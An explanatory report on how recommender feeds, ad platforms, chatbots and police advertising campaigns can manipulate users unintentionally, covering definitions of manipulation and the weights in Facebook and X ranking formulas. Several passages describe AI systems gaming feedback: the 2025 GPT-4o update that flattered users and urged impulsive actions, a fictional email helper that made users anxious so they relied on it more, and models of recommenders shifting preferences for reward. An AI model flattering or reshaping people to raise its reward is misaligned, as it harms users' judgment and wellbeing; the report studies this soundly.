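# How Persuasion Software Built for Advertising or Policing Can Become Manipulative, and How to Tell

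## Persuasion systems and how harm can arise unintended

A persuasion system is software that chooses what people see or are told in order to change what they do, buy or believe. Examples include social media feeds, many chatbots, online advertising platforms, and the campaigns that police forces now buy through those platforms. The company or public body that runs such a system is its operator. A persuasion system can cause harm that its operator does not intend. The operator gives the software an objective, which is a quantity to increase, and the software may increase it in ways that nobody at the organization chose or even knows about.

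The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. A video service can easily record how long a person spent watching, but it can't record whether the videos did them any good. Much of what can go wrong starts where the proxy differs from what it stands for.

### What four systems measure and adjust

A recommender system selects and orders the items in each user's feed by predicting how that user will respond. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, sets out the steps for posts from a user's own friends, Pages and groups. The software collects the candidate posts, leaving out those flagged under the platform's rules, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Further models predict what the user will do with each post, and the posts then appear in order of a single relevance score. The models predict small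 acts, such as whether the user will scroll past, open the post full-screen, or follow a link out of Facebook and, if so, how long they will stay away. The inputs are also small details, such as how many seconds the user spent on status updates over the past two weeks.

Recorded activity of this kind is engagement, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains why almost every platform ranks by it. A company may care about revenue, about whether users come back, perhaps about civic life. None of these tells the software which post to put in front of one person at one moment, whereas feedback on clicks and comments arrives at once and for every post. Facebook's 2018 formula, as Narayanan reconstructs it from company statements and leaked documents, was roughly a weighted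 sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

with a further adjustment for how close the user is to the person posting. Each P is the probability of that action, which a machine-learned model estimates from past behaviour. Each w is a weight that staff set by hand. So people at the company decide what counts and by how much, and the software works out which posts score well.

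Recommendation software does this without any theory of human weakness. Narayanan points out that platforms put very little psychological knowledge into these algorithms, which mostly look for patterns in what people did before. Their predictions are accurate in aggregate but not for individual posts. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them. Besides clicks, Meta's ranking includes predictions based on surveys that ask users whether a post was "worth your time."

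On an advertising platform, the advertiser and the platform share the goal-setting. The advertiser supplies the message, specifies the acceptable audience and chooses the result it wants, such as a click or a purchase. The platform handles ad delivery, the automated choice of who within that audience sees the advertisement. Adheart's *Meta updated its ad ranking system*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes the rough sequence on Facebook and Instagram: the software looks at the user's clicks, purchases and interests, lists possible advertisements, ranks them by the chance of a click or a sale, and runs an auction, all in under a second. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of how a platform works internally, but the central step, ranking by likely response, also drives the feed.

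A chatbot can learn from its users' ratings through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which actions followed by more reward become more frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and tunes it on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers prompts, reward signals rate each answer, and training makes higher-rated answers more likely. OpenAI picks the signals and their relative weights, and the training process then adjusts the model automatically. The signals cover correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer, which the company can judge from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

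The last system is a hybrid in which the police set the goal and an advertising platform delivers the message. *Influence Policing* (Horgan, Collier and colleagues, 2024) uses its title phrase for the targeted advertising and behavioural messaging that police and security bodies use to try to prevent crime. Police Scotland has had a team for such campaigns since 2018. An earlier report, also called *Influence Policing* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), found that the force develops most of its campaigns in-house and buys the advertising space with commercial partners. The platform then adjusts who sees the advertisements, and its algorithms sometimes redirect the campaign. The force gets back mostly counts of views and click-throughs, which the researchers call "vanity" metrics. Neither the force nor the platform has a ready measure of whether anyone refrained from an offence.

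### How an ordinary goal turns harmful

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, includes a short story called "The Cynical Email Helper". In the story, a technology company adds a feature to its email service that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each draft is a good idea. The feature learns from positive feedback, which it receives whenever the user sends the draft. When Julia invites the user to a party at eight, the helper suggests asking to come at nine, and adds that there is no need to mention the earlier plans with Kevin, since Julia might be jealous or offended. Notes like this make users nervous but also make them feel supported through a tricky situation, so they send the draft, and the helper gradually produces more such notes. Years later, a large share of the population is anxious about writing to one another and quick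 to take offence.

The helper in this story is fictional, so the story is not evidence and does not show how often real products behave this way. It is useful because the reader can see every step and can see that no engineer designed the harm, which is what matters most to an assessor.

The first of the story's two problems is that the proxy doesn't reliably measure benefit. The company took sending a draft as a sign that the draft was good, but users also send drafts because they are worried, and the feedback doesn't distinguish the two cases. The company later wishes it had asked people how they felt about their email, separately from counting how much they used the feature.

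Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click rate, and Narayanan reports that clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread everywhere until the company switched to expected watch time. He explains the advertisements for earwax and toenail-fungus remedies on news sites in a similar way. So few people click on any advertisement that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertisement counts as a success, and the software records nothing about the people who are repelled and leave. This explanation is his inference, though a likely one. Short-term results can also mislead. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

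The best-documented chatbot case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a company gives a change to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained the cause more cautiously, saying that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone,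 may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the user ratings alone contributed.

The other failure in the email story is that the system gains by changing people. A bad proxy alone mismeasures a person without changing her, but here the software changes her, and the number rises as a result. The helper's users become more anxious, and anxious people have more use for a helper. A change in what a person wants is called a preference shift. Critch and Russell borrow the term "racketeering" from criminal law for a system that creates new problems for its users and so deepens their reliance on it. They distinguish this from deception, in which the system tricks people into overrating its help. A companion story applies the idea to governments. Software that mediates between states learns to settle each small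 dispute to the satisfaction of the staff involved, while the treaties grow so complex that no state can manage without it.

It is harder to say how far real systems do this. Critch and Russell hold that reinforcement learning can "in principle" lead a system to manipulate people, which for now can mean influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment. The email helper in the story needs no foresight, because each nervous note is rewarded immediately and the anxiety builds up as a by-product. A system whose training adds up reward over months could go further and give up some approval now to make the user more dependent later. Whether a given product can learn to do that depends on how its operator trained it, so an assessor has to find out how it was trained.

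Harm can also arise when a tool moves to a setting or audience it does not suit, even if the tool itself has not changed. Critch and Russell illustrate this with another invented product, a chatbot for talking about life stresses. It does well in a six-month trial that did not recruit groups of friends, then goes viral until more than half of people in their twenties use it. When whole groups of friends hear the same advice to "get some distance from their stressors", they take it far more seriously than the testers did, and quit their jobs and courses together.

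After the 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. Users made this shift without anyone planning it. Police forces have made a similar shift deliberately. Horgan and colleagues describe forces adopting infrastructure designed for commercial marketing, which reaches people when they would normally be deciding what to buy. If a shoe advertisement reaches the wrong person, the shoe company wastes a fraction of a penny. Some police advertisements target people whom the force has profiled as at risk of offending, so a wrong guess can also harm the recipient.

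*TASRA* sorts risks into six types by accountability. In the first, no one person or group is responsible, as when trading programs from many firms interacted to produce the "flash crash" of 2010. The second and third cover technology whose effects turn out bigger than its makers expected (the advice bot) or worse (the email helper). The fourth is wilful indifference, and the last two cover deliberate misuse. For unintended harm, the distinction between the third and fourth types matters most, because an operator can move from one to the other without changing the software. In the story for the fourth type, employees warn that nobody is checking whether their company's automated A/B testing benefits users, but the company is making money and it never seems the right time to address the problem. An outside audit then finds nothing, because the testing system is too opaque to analyse.

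### What Kokotajlo and Barnes forecast

Two essays from before ChatGPT's release tried to predict how far persuasion tools would develop. Kokotajlo (2020) listed six kinds in *Persuasion Tools*, a self-described speculative essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Four are recognisable products: analysers that test and target messages, feeds, chatbots, and coaching tools that read a conversation and advise one party on how to win over the other. The other two, drugs that make people suggestible and inputs crafted to turn an AI system against its own side, are more remote.

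Kokotajlo expected progress to be "gradual and slow", with defences improving too, so that society would become worse at working out what is true, but not drastically worse. The case for worrying anyway was that even a coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed would be a big deal, and that software can learn constantly from a whole population, whereas older propagandists got late and noisy feedback. Kokotajlo gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem outranks AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

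*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) argues that even if nobody tries to build a persuader, training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Deliberate training would also be affordable, since at $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. Barnes defined a "highly competent" persuader as an AI that about half of people, after talking with it for as long as they liked, would trust above other sources for the next few days. Barnes put the chance of this becoming feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods at 15 per cent, and gave 30 per cent each to two milder products: a companion with the influence of an opinionated partner, and an assistant that people let filter their news. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and gave reasons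 for doubt. Political canvassing seems to move few people, and evolution ought to have left humans hard to manipulate in a short encounter with someone they have no reason to trust.

The essay's central scenario is set five years after the essay was written, or about now. In it, assistants get their best feedback when they argue for the user's existing position and caricature the other side, so they do it more. The GPT-4o update was similar but lasted only days, while in the scenario the habit persists for years with no real effort to fix it. However, one flagrant case that an operator caught is little evidence about milder ones that pass every test.

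### The order of the checks

An assessor first defines manipulation, because logs and experiments cannot be used to identify it without a definition. The assessor then reads what the system is rewarded for, since a poor proxy is often visible in the written objective. From there, the assessor can work out whether changing users would increase the system's reward and, for advertising, check who actually receives the ads the platform delivers.

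The next step is to measure what a feed does to its users, whether a language model persuades or flatters at the expense of truth, and how a chatbot behaves when its job is to sell or to keep the user talking. A police or border-agency campaign needs a separate review because its operator has powers that no shop has. The platform's figures also may not show blowback, which is an effect that runs against the campaign's purpose or damages trust in the agency. Correction comes last because it depends on how the harm arose. A better measure can fix a bad proxy, but it will do little for a tool used in the wrong setting.

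## Deciding what counts as manipulation

So far, this report has used "manipulation" to mean influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. That definition is enough to raise a suspicion about a product, but not to decide whether the suspicion is correct. Philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation between two people, and many of their definitions assume that the manipulator intends it. People assessing software need a standard that also works when nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

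*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that definitions of manipulation combine in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It discusses how someone might test for each but offers no single definition.

### The four features

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives during training. The incentive comes from how the operator set up the training, so the software need not want anything. To look for incentives, an analyst can draw a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows from the post the system picks to the user's mood, from the mood to tomorrow's clicks, and from the clicks to the reward. If a path from the system's choice to its reward runs through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to alter that mood. It may never act on the incentive, perhaps because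 it had too little data to learn that altering the mood raises its reward. Conversely, a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages, even though nobody set out to reward those habits.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues define intent by what a system does, so the system doesn't need a mind to have it. A system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how that behaviour affects its objective. This definition doesn't move responsibility from the designers to the software. It is meant to separate a reliable pattern from an accident. A recommender system that is trying out posts at random may hit on one that upsets a user and raises clicks, and it would be odd to call that manipulation if it doesn't happen again. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect users and see whether its behaviour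 adapts to maintain its influence. Few outsiders have the access to run such a test, and researchers have not agreed on how much adaptation would count.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users is unreliable because they may be wrong about how a feed works, and asking whether it changed them makes them more likely to say yes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while one who knows and doesn't accept it is being coerced. The claim about coercion is too broad, because coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, and a shopper who recognises a countdown clock as a pressure tactic and resents it can still close the page.

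The last feature, harm, depends on a comparison: would this person have been better off if the system had not acted?

An assessor who requires all four features will find almost no software manipulative, because intent is so hard to establish. Dropping the intent requirement means also counting software whose effects were accidental. It is sensible to record a separate finding on each feature, because each calls for different evidence and, later, different corrections.

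### Rival definitions

The best-known account in policy debates treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it encourages people to stop and think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", because it works outside awareness and relies on a bias. The paper's online example is an advertisement for a psychiatrist. The advertisement is harmless when shown to people looking for health information, but it becomes manipulative if software shows it only to people suspected of being depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst.

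On this view, manipulation always does some harm, even when it leads people towards their own goals, because it takes away some of their control over the decision. A greater benefit may still justify it. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy must be shown by testing. An assessor who finds that an influence was hidden therefore can't record "harm to autonomy" as a second finding without testing for it.

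The word "intentionally" is harder to apply here because, read strictly, it excludes every case in which the software found the weakness by itself. One solution, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues take from the philosopher Marcia Baron, is to require only that a manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about how to reach it. That would cover an operator who wants more viewing time, hears from staff that the system is getting it by upsetting people, and lets it continue.

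Others don't think manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that people can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. Someone still scrolling at midnight, for example, may know exactly why the next video appeared. For Ashton and Franklin, manipulation happens without the person's permission.

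Recent work on chatbots stays close to the older accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The study separates process harm, which manipulation always involves, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. In its experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

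| Account | Must it be intended? | Must it be hidden? | What else marks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | It exploits a weakness in how the person decides |
| Ashton and Franklin | Yes | No | The person gave no permission |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Not a separate condition | It gets round the person's reasoning |
| Carroll, Chan and colleagues | Left open | Probably | Incentive and harm, both left open |

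The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a kind of influence they call a nudge, which changes the setting in which people choose, for example through a default or a reminder, but leaves every option open. Sunstein (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that it is pointless to object to nudging as such, because every choice has some setting. A feed, for example, has to show posts in some order. But that doesn't make every order acceptable, and Sunstein agrees that particular nudges can be wrong. He thinks a convincing objection is very unlikely if the aim is legitimate and the nudge is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. Most commercial feeds don't meet the transparency condition, because their ranking models are proprietary.

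Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, avoid the argument over the word altogether. They treat influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and they list the candidates under five headings:

- **Secrecy:** the person is not fully aware of the intent to influence, or of the means.
- **Harm:** the influence causes harm.
- **Agency:** it removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, happens without consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist.
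- **Privacy:** it uses personal information in a way the person did not expect, or it depends on mass surveillance.
- **Exogeneity:** it puts someone else's interests ahead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another.

The split within secrecy is especially useful for feeds, because a user may know that an app is built to maximise viewing time without knowing which methods it uses to do so. SHAPE's weakness is that it doesn't weight its headings or set a threshold for how many make a product manipulative. Almost any commercial product will score under at least one.

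It therefore helps to ask separately whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong, as *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) does in its taxonomy of emotional manipulation. The hidden-influence account is better suited to the first question and SHAPE to the second. Legal definitions add further conditions, such as significant harm, which matter when choosing a correction.

### Influence compared with what?

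Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a good nudge is that it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". This is easy to apply when people already know what they want. In Sunstein (2017), *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor's text messages plainly help him. The standard is harder to apply to Mary, whose default is a cheap Bronze health plan. She likes it and has no interest in switching, but she would like an expensive Gold plan equally well if that were the default. Because she approves of whichever plan she gets, her approval can't show which default is right. Sunstein concludes that somebody has to look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

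Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to one possible repair, which is to ask what Mary would want if she made no mistakes. He argues that this assumes a stable ranking of options underneath the mistakes, and that behavioural economics has found that people don't have one. The problem grows with the size of the change. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy either way.

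Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the difficulty into mathematics. Standard reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. Their model replaces it with a family of functions,

R_θ(s, a, s′),

where θ is the person's current state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and moods. The function gives the rating that a person in state θ would give when the system takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so the same event can get different ratings from the same person at different times, and someone has to decide whose rating counts.

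Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now rates being shown conspiracy material at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates the material at 100. Suppose the system adds up his ratings as they come in, over H rounds:

- always showing the material: −100 + 100(H − 1)
- always leaving him alone: 10H

With two rounds, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. With three, conversion scores 100 against 30, and the gap keeps growing with more rounds. Nobody told the system to convert Bob, and he is glad afterwards. If the system counted only his final opinion, a single round would be enough for conversion to score higher. A person's later approval is therefore weak evidence in favour of a system that could have produced it. That leaves an assessor with three other possible baselines.

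**The user's earlier preferences.** Judging the system by what Bob wanted at the start can entrench harmful preferences. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the operator measured his preferences, then by this standard the system should keep him one, and even pull him back if he begins to doubt. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences may keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts he came in with. Measuring again later may not help, since a person who is locked in may repeat the locked-in preference. This baseline also doesn't reliably prevent unwelcome change. In another example, Derek has always wanted to be a poet. The system pushes him into it and he finds that he hates the life, but by his original preferences he should remain a poet for good.

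A cruder version counts any change from the starting point as harm, which would mean that a news service harms its readers whenever they learn something from it.

**The preferences the user would have had without the system.** This baseline allows for the fact that people change anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use it to define influence: a system influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define. For a feed, it could mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and each could give a different answer. Someone may also drift into extreme views without the system, and a system required to match that baseline could not help them out of those views. If the operator forbids every departure from the baseline, the only permitted policy in most of the examples is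 to do nothing, which would rule out a good tutor as well as a bad feed.

**The user's preferences about how they are changed.** Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone will never separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some people want to be changed. Telling them apart also requires knowing a person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, while one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. People also generally welcome change that comes from their own learning and resent change that an outsider engineers. A recommender system could therefore ask users first, much as film ratings warn viewers before a film starts.

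This is the most attractive of the three, but a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then make the other changes with apparent permission. Ashton and Franklin concede this and say that nobody knows how hard it would be. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that when asked what they prefer, people often form the preference while answering, so wording and order alter the reply. If the operator infers the answer instead, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that acting on a poor estimate of what someone would want on reflection can undermine the autonomy it was meant to protect. An operator may also be reluctant to ask, because people may say they want to spend less time on its app.

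None of the eight objectives that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared fixes this. Each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their strictest proposal permits a policy only if every version of the person, before and after being influenced, rates it at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

They also give a reason to think that no formula will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudge, while energised Diana is grateful and would want it again. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with Bob's original preferences and Diana's later ones. A rule based only on the numbers can't do both. The assessor has to judge what happened to the person, for instance by asking whether their preferences changed because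 they learned something or merely through repeated exposure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a similar line between learning, which leaves a person's preferences better informed, and drift, which only makes them different.

I would still have an assessor work through all three baselines in writing before seeing any results. If all three lead to the same verdict, the finding is fairly secure. Otherwise, the assessor should state in the report which baseline the verdict depends on.

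### Three cases

**A default setting.** A university enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. One employee, Edna, had always meant to join but never got round to it, so the default matches her earlier preferences, and she endorses it afterwards. Whether it is manipulative on the hidden-influence account is less clear. The default works through inertia, which is a weakness, but it uses that inertia to undo the harm it was causing. If the university announces the change and makes opting out easy, there is little left to object to.

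Mary's health plan also uses a default, but the result is different. She has no earlier preference to consult, and "without the default" means little because something has to happen to people who don't choose. SHAPE's last heading is the most useful here. If the insurer earns more from Gold, and informed people who choose actively mostly take Bronze, the default serves the insurer.

The definitions disagree most about a feed that makes a user angrier. If angry users click more, the system has an incentive to make them angry. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think such incentives plausibly explain part of the spread of angry content, along with the behaviour of users and publishers. They note that companies have had to deliberately rank such content lower. The feed's methods are hidden from the user, even if its goal isn't. But nobody intended the anger, so on a strict reading of Susser and colleagues,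 this isn't manipulation until the operator learns of it and carries on.

Whether a feed has harmed a user by making them angry depends on what it is compared with. The user might have become just as angry reading posts in chronological order, or might have good reason to be angry about the events described in the posts. Asking the user helps somewhat. A user who says "I keep reading this stuff and I wish I didn't" is describing a guilty pleasure that the feed encourages. An assessor can report an incentive, a hidden method and an unwelcome change without deciding whether they amount to manipulation, and the operator has reason to act on those findings either way.

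**An advertisement whose sender is hidden.** A company might pay for a post that looks like an ordinary user's recommendation. Susser and colleagues call such advertising a Trojan horse, because it makes a sales pitch hard to distinguish from a chat with friends. SHAPE lists it as secrecy of intent, and it fails Sunstein's transparency condition. The accounts nearly agree that this is manipulation, even if every sentence in the post is true, because a true statement can still mislead.

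The three baselines are less useful in this case. A single advertisement may get someone to buy a product without changing their preferences, so a test that looks only for preference shifts will miss its effect. A more direct test is to show the same message to two similar groups and name the sender to only one. If fewer people in that group believe the message or act on it, some of the message's effect on the other group came from hiding the sender. If both groups respond the same way, hiding the sender had no measurable effect on the outcome, but the people who weren't told still had no chance to take the sender into account.

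## Reading what the system is rewarded for

Once an assessor has chosen a definition of manipulation, the easiest evidence to collect is the system's objective, because someone at the operator had to write it down. For a feed, the objective is usually a ranking formula like the one Facebook used in 2018, which was a weighted sum of predicted responses.

### How the weights decide the order

Suppose a hypothetical feed predicts only likes and comments, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. Post A shows a friend's new kitchen, and the user has a 20 per cent chance of liking it and a 1 per cent chance of commenting. Post B complains about parking on her street, and she has a 5 per cent chance of liking it and a 4 per cent chance of commenting.

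- Post A: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.35
- Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65

The parking complaint ranks first, although she is four times as likely to like the kitchen post. If staff cut the comment weight to 3, the kitchen post scores 0.23 and the complaint 0.17, so the order reverses even though the posts and the user are the same. The two posts tie at a weight of 5, where the kitchen post's lead in likes (0.15) equals five times the complaint's lead in comments (0.03).

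A weight's effect on a post's score depends on the probability it multiplies. People comment on posts far less often than they like them, so a comment needs a large weight to affect the order. When X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed, its documentation described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report to the moderators a weight of −234. The formula multiplies the report weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report this post. If that chance is one in a thousand, the term subtracts 0.234, roughly what a 47 per cent chance of a like would add. Some people instead divided one weight by the other and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The blog post is second-hand evidence,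 so an assessor should check its numbers against the code.

Small weights can mislead in the other direction, by making a signal look negligible when it isn't. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the fact that it apparently had no term for pausing over a tweet while scrolling, because rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The later code, on JOPR's reading, gives each second of predicted viewing a weight of 0.004. Ten seconds therefore adds 0.04, more than the 0.025 added by a 5 per cent chance of a like.

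The same code then adjusts some posts' scores after computing the sum. A second post by one author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The advertising software may then reorder posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content.

The formula usually serves another objective. Staff A/B test new weights and keep the version that does best on some company measure, often retention (whether users come back). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop of industry and academic experts, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. It also found that adding quality signals and surveys about individual posts can raise retention further. So an operator can't assume that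 it has to rank on engagement alone to keep its users.

An assessor therefore needs both the formula and the rule for approving changes to it, but even these may not reveal the platform's aims. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) sorts the possible aims of a recommender system into sixteen categories. One is independent advice, which serves as the benchmark, and the other fifteen include selling the platform's own products, showing sponsored items, and making users more dependent on the company's other services. A single ranking choice can serve several of these aims.

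### What happened when YouTube and Facebook changed the formula

In 2012, YouTube switched from clicks to watch time as its measure of what viewers valued. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in a 2021 company blog post that views fell by 20 per cent when the company made the change. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought watch time was the better measure. Watch time is still imperfect, since people can watch for an hour and regret it. The company later began asking viewers to rate videos and counted "valued watchtime", the time they spent on videos they gave four or five stars.

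Many critics suspected that YouTube's recommendations pulled people towards extreme political channels. The suspicion was reasonable given what the system was rewarded for, but later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through links from elsewhere or their own subscriptions. A risky objective is a reason to check the data for harm, but any harm found may have another cause.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. They showed that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017. Under the weights listed in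 the documents, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30.

The proxy is plausible because friends who write to each other at length probably get more out of Facebook than people who scroll in silence. But the formula also gave points for long comments from strangers quarrelling about immigration. Company researchers warned that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and toxic material were unusually common among reshares. Staff proposed reducing the boost for posts likely to set off long chains of resharing. Facebook did so for civic and health topics in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, by then one of the company's main internal measures.

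Facebook replied that people will exploit weaknesses in any ranking system and that it had a team working on them. Zuckerberg also said it was illogical to think that the company deliberately promotes anger for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear next to angry posts. That is a fair response to the charge of intent but a weaker one to the documents, which describe a side effect that staff had reported and a remedy that managers judged partly by how much it would lower the proxy.

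One later change suggests that Facebook could sometimes reduce harmful content without losing user activity. The Washington Post reported, from the same disclosures, that Facebook had counted an angry-face reaction as five likes and cut that weight in stages to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

### Whether users want what the formula promotes

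The Facebook documents record what staff believed, and outsiders cannot rerun the company's analyses. Two studies of Twitter collected independent data by installing software in users' browsers.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. An overlay hid the page during collection so that users wouldn't see the tweets before the survey. Users then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including how angry its author was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

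The table gives three of the results. Each number is the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers varied in the chronological feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

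The ranked feed was also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 in each case. After reading its tweets, users felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The differences are small to moderate, but the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results held up after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Using labels from the language model GPT-4 instead of the users' own judgments gave similar results.

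Milli and colleagues had hypothesized that the ranked feed would make people happier and less upset, reasoning that a company testing for retention would end up with a pleasant feed. The feed did make people somewhat happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last row of the table matters most to an assessor. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour indicated that they preferred it. When asked, users preferred it only slightly, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. An operator that looked only at the overall average would have seen a small improvement and missed that users liked the political tweets less.

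Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's answers, scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. The re-sorting had only those twenty or so tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement formula, so the result is little guide to what a platform could do with all its tweets. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

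The more recent study measured values instead of wishes. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, chosen to match the country on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants said how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and dominance. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, and compared that ranking with each person's own using a correlation, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and −1 means they are exact opposites.

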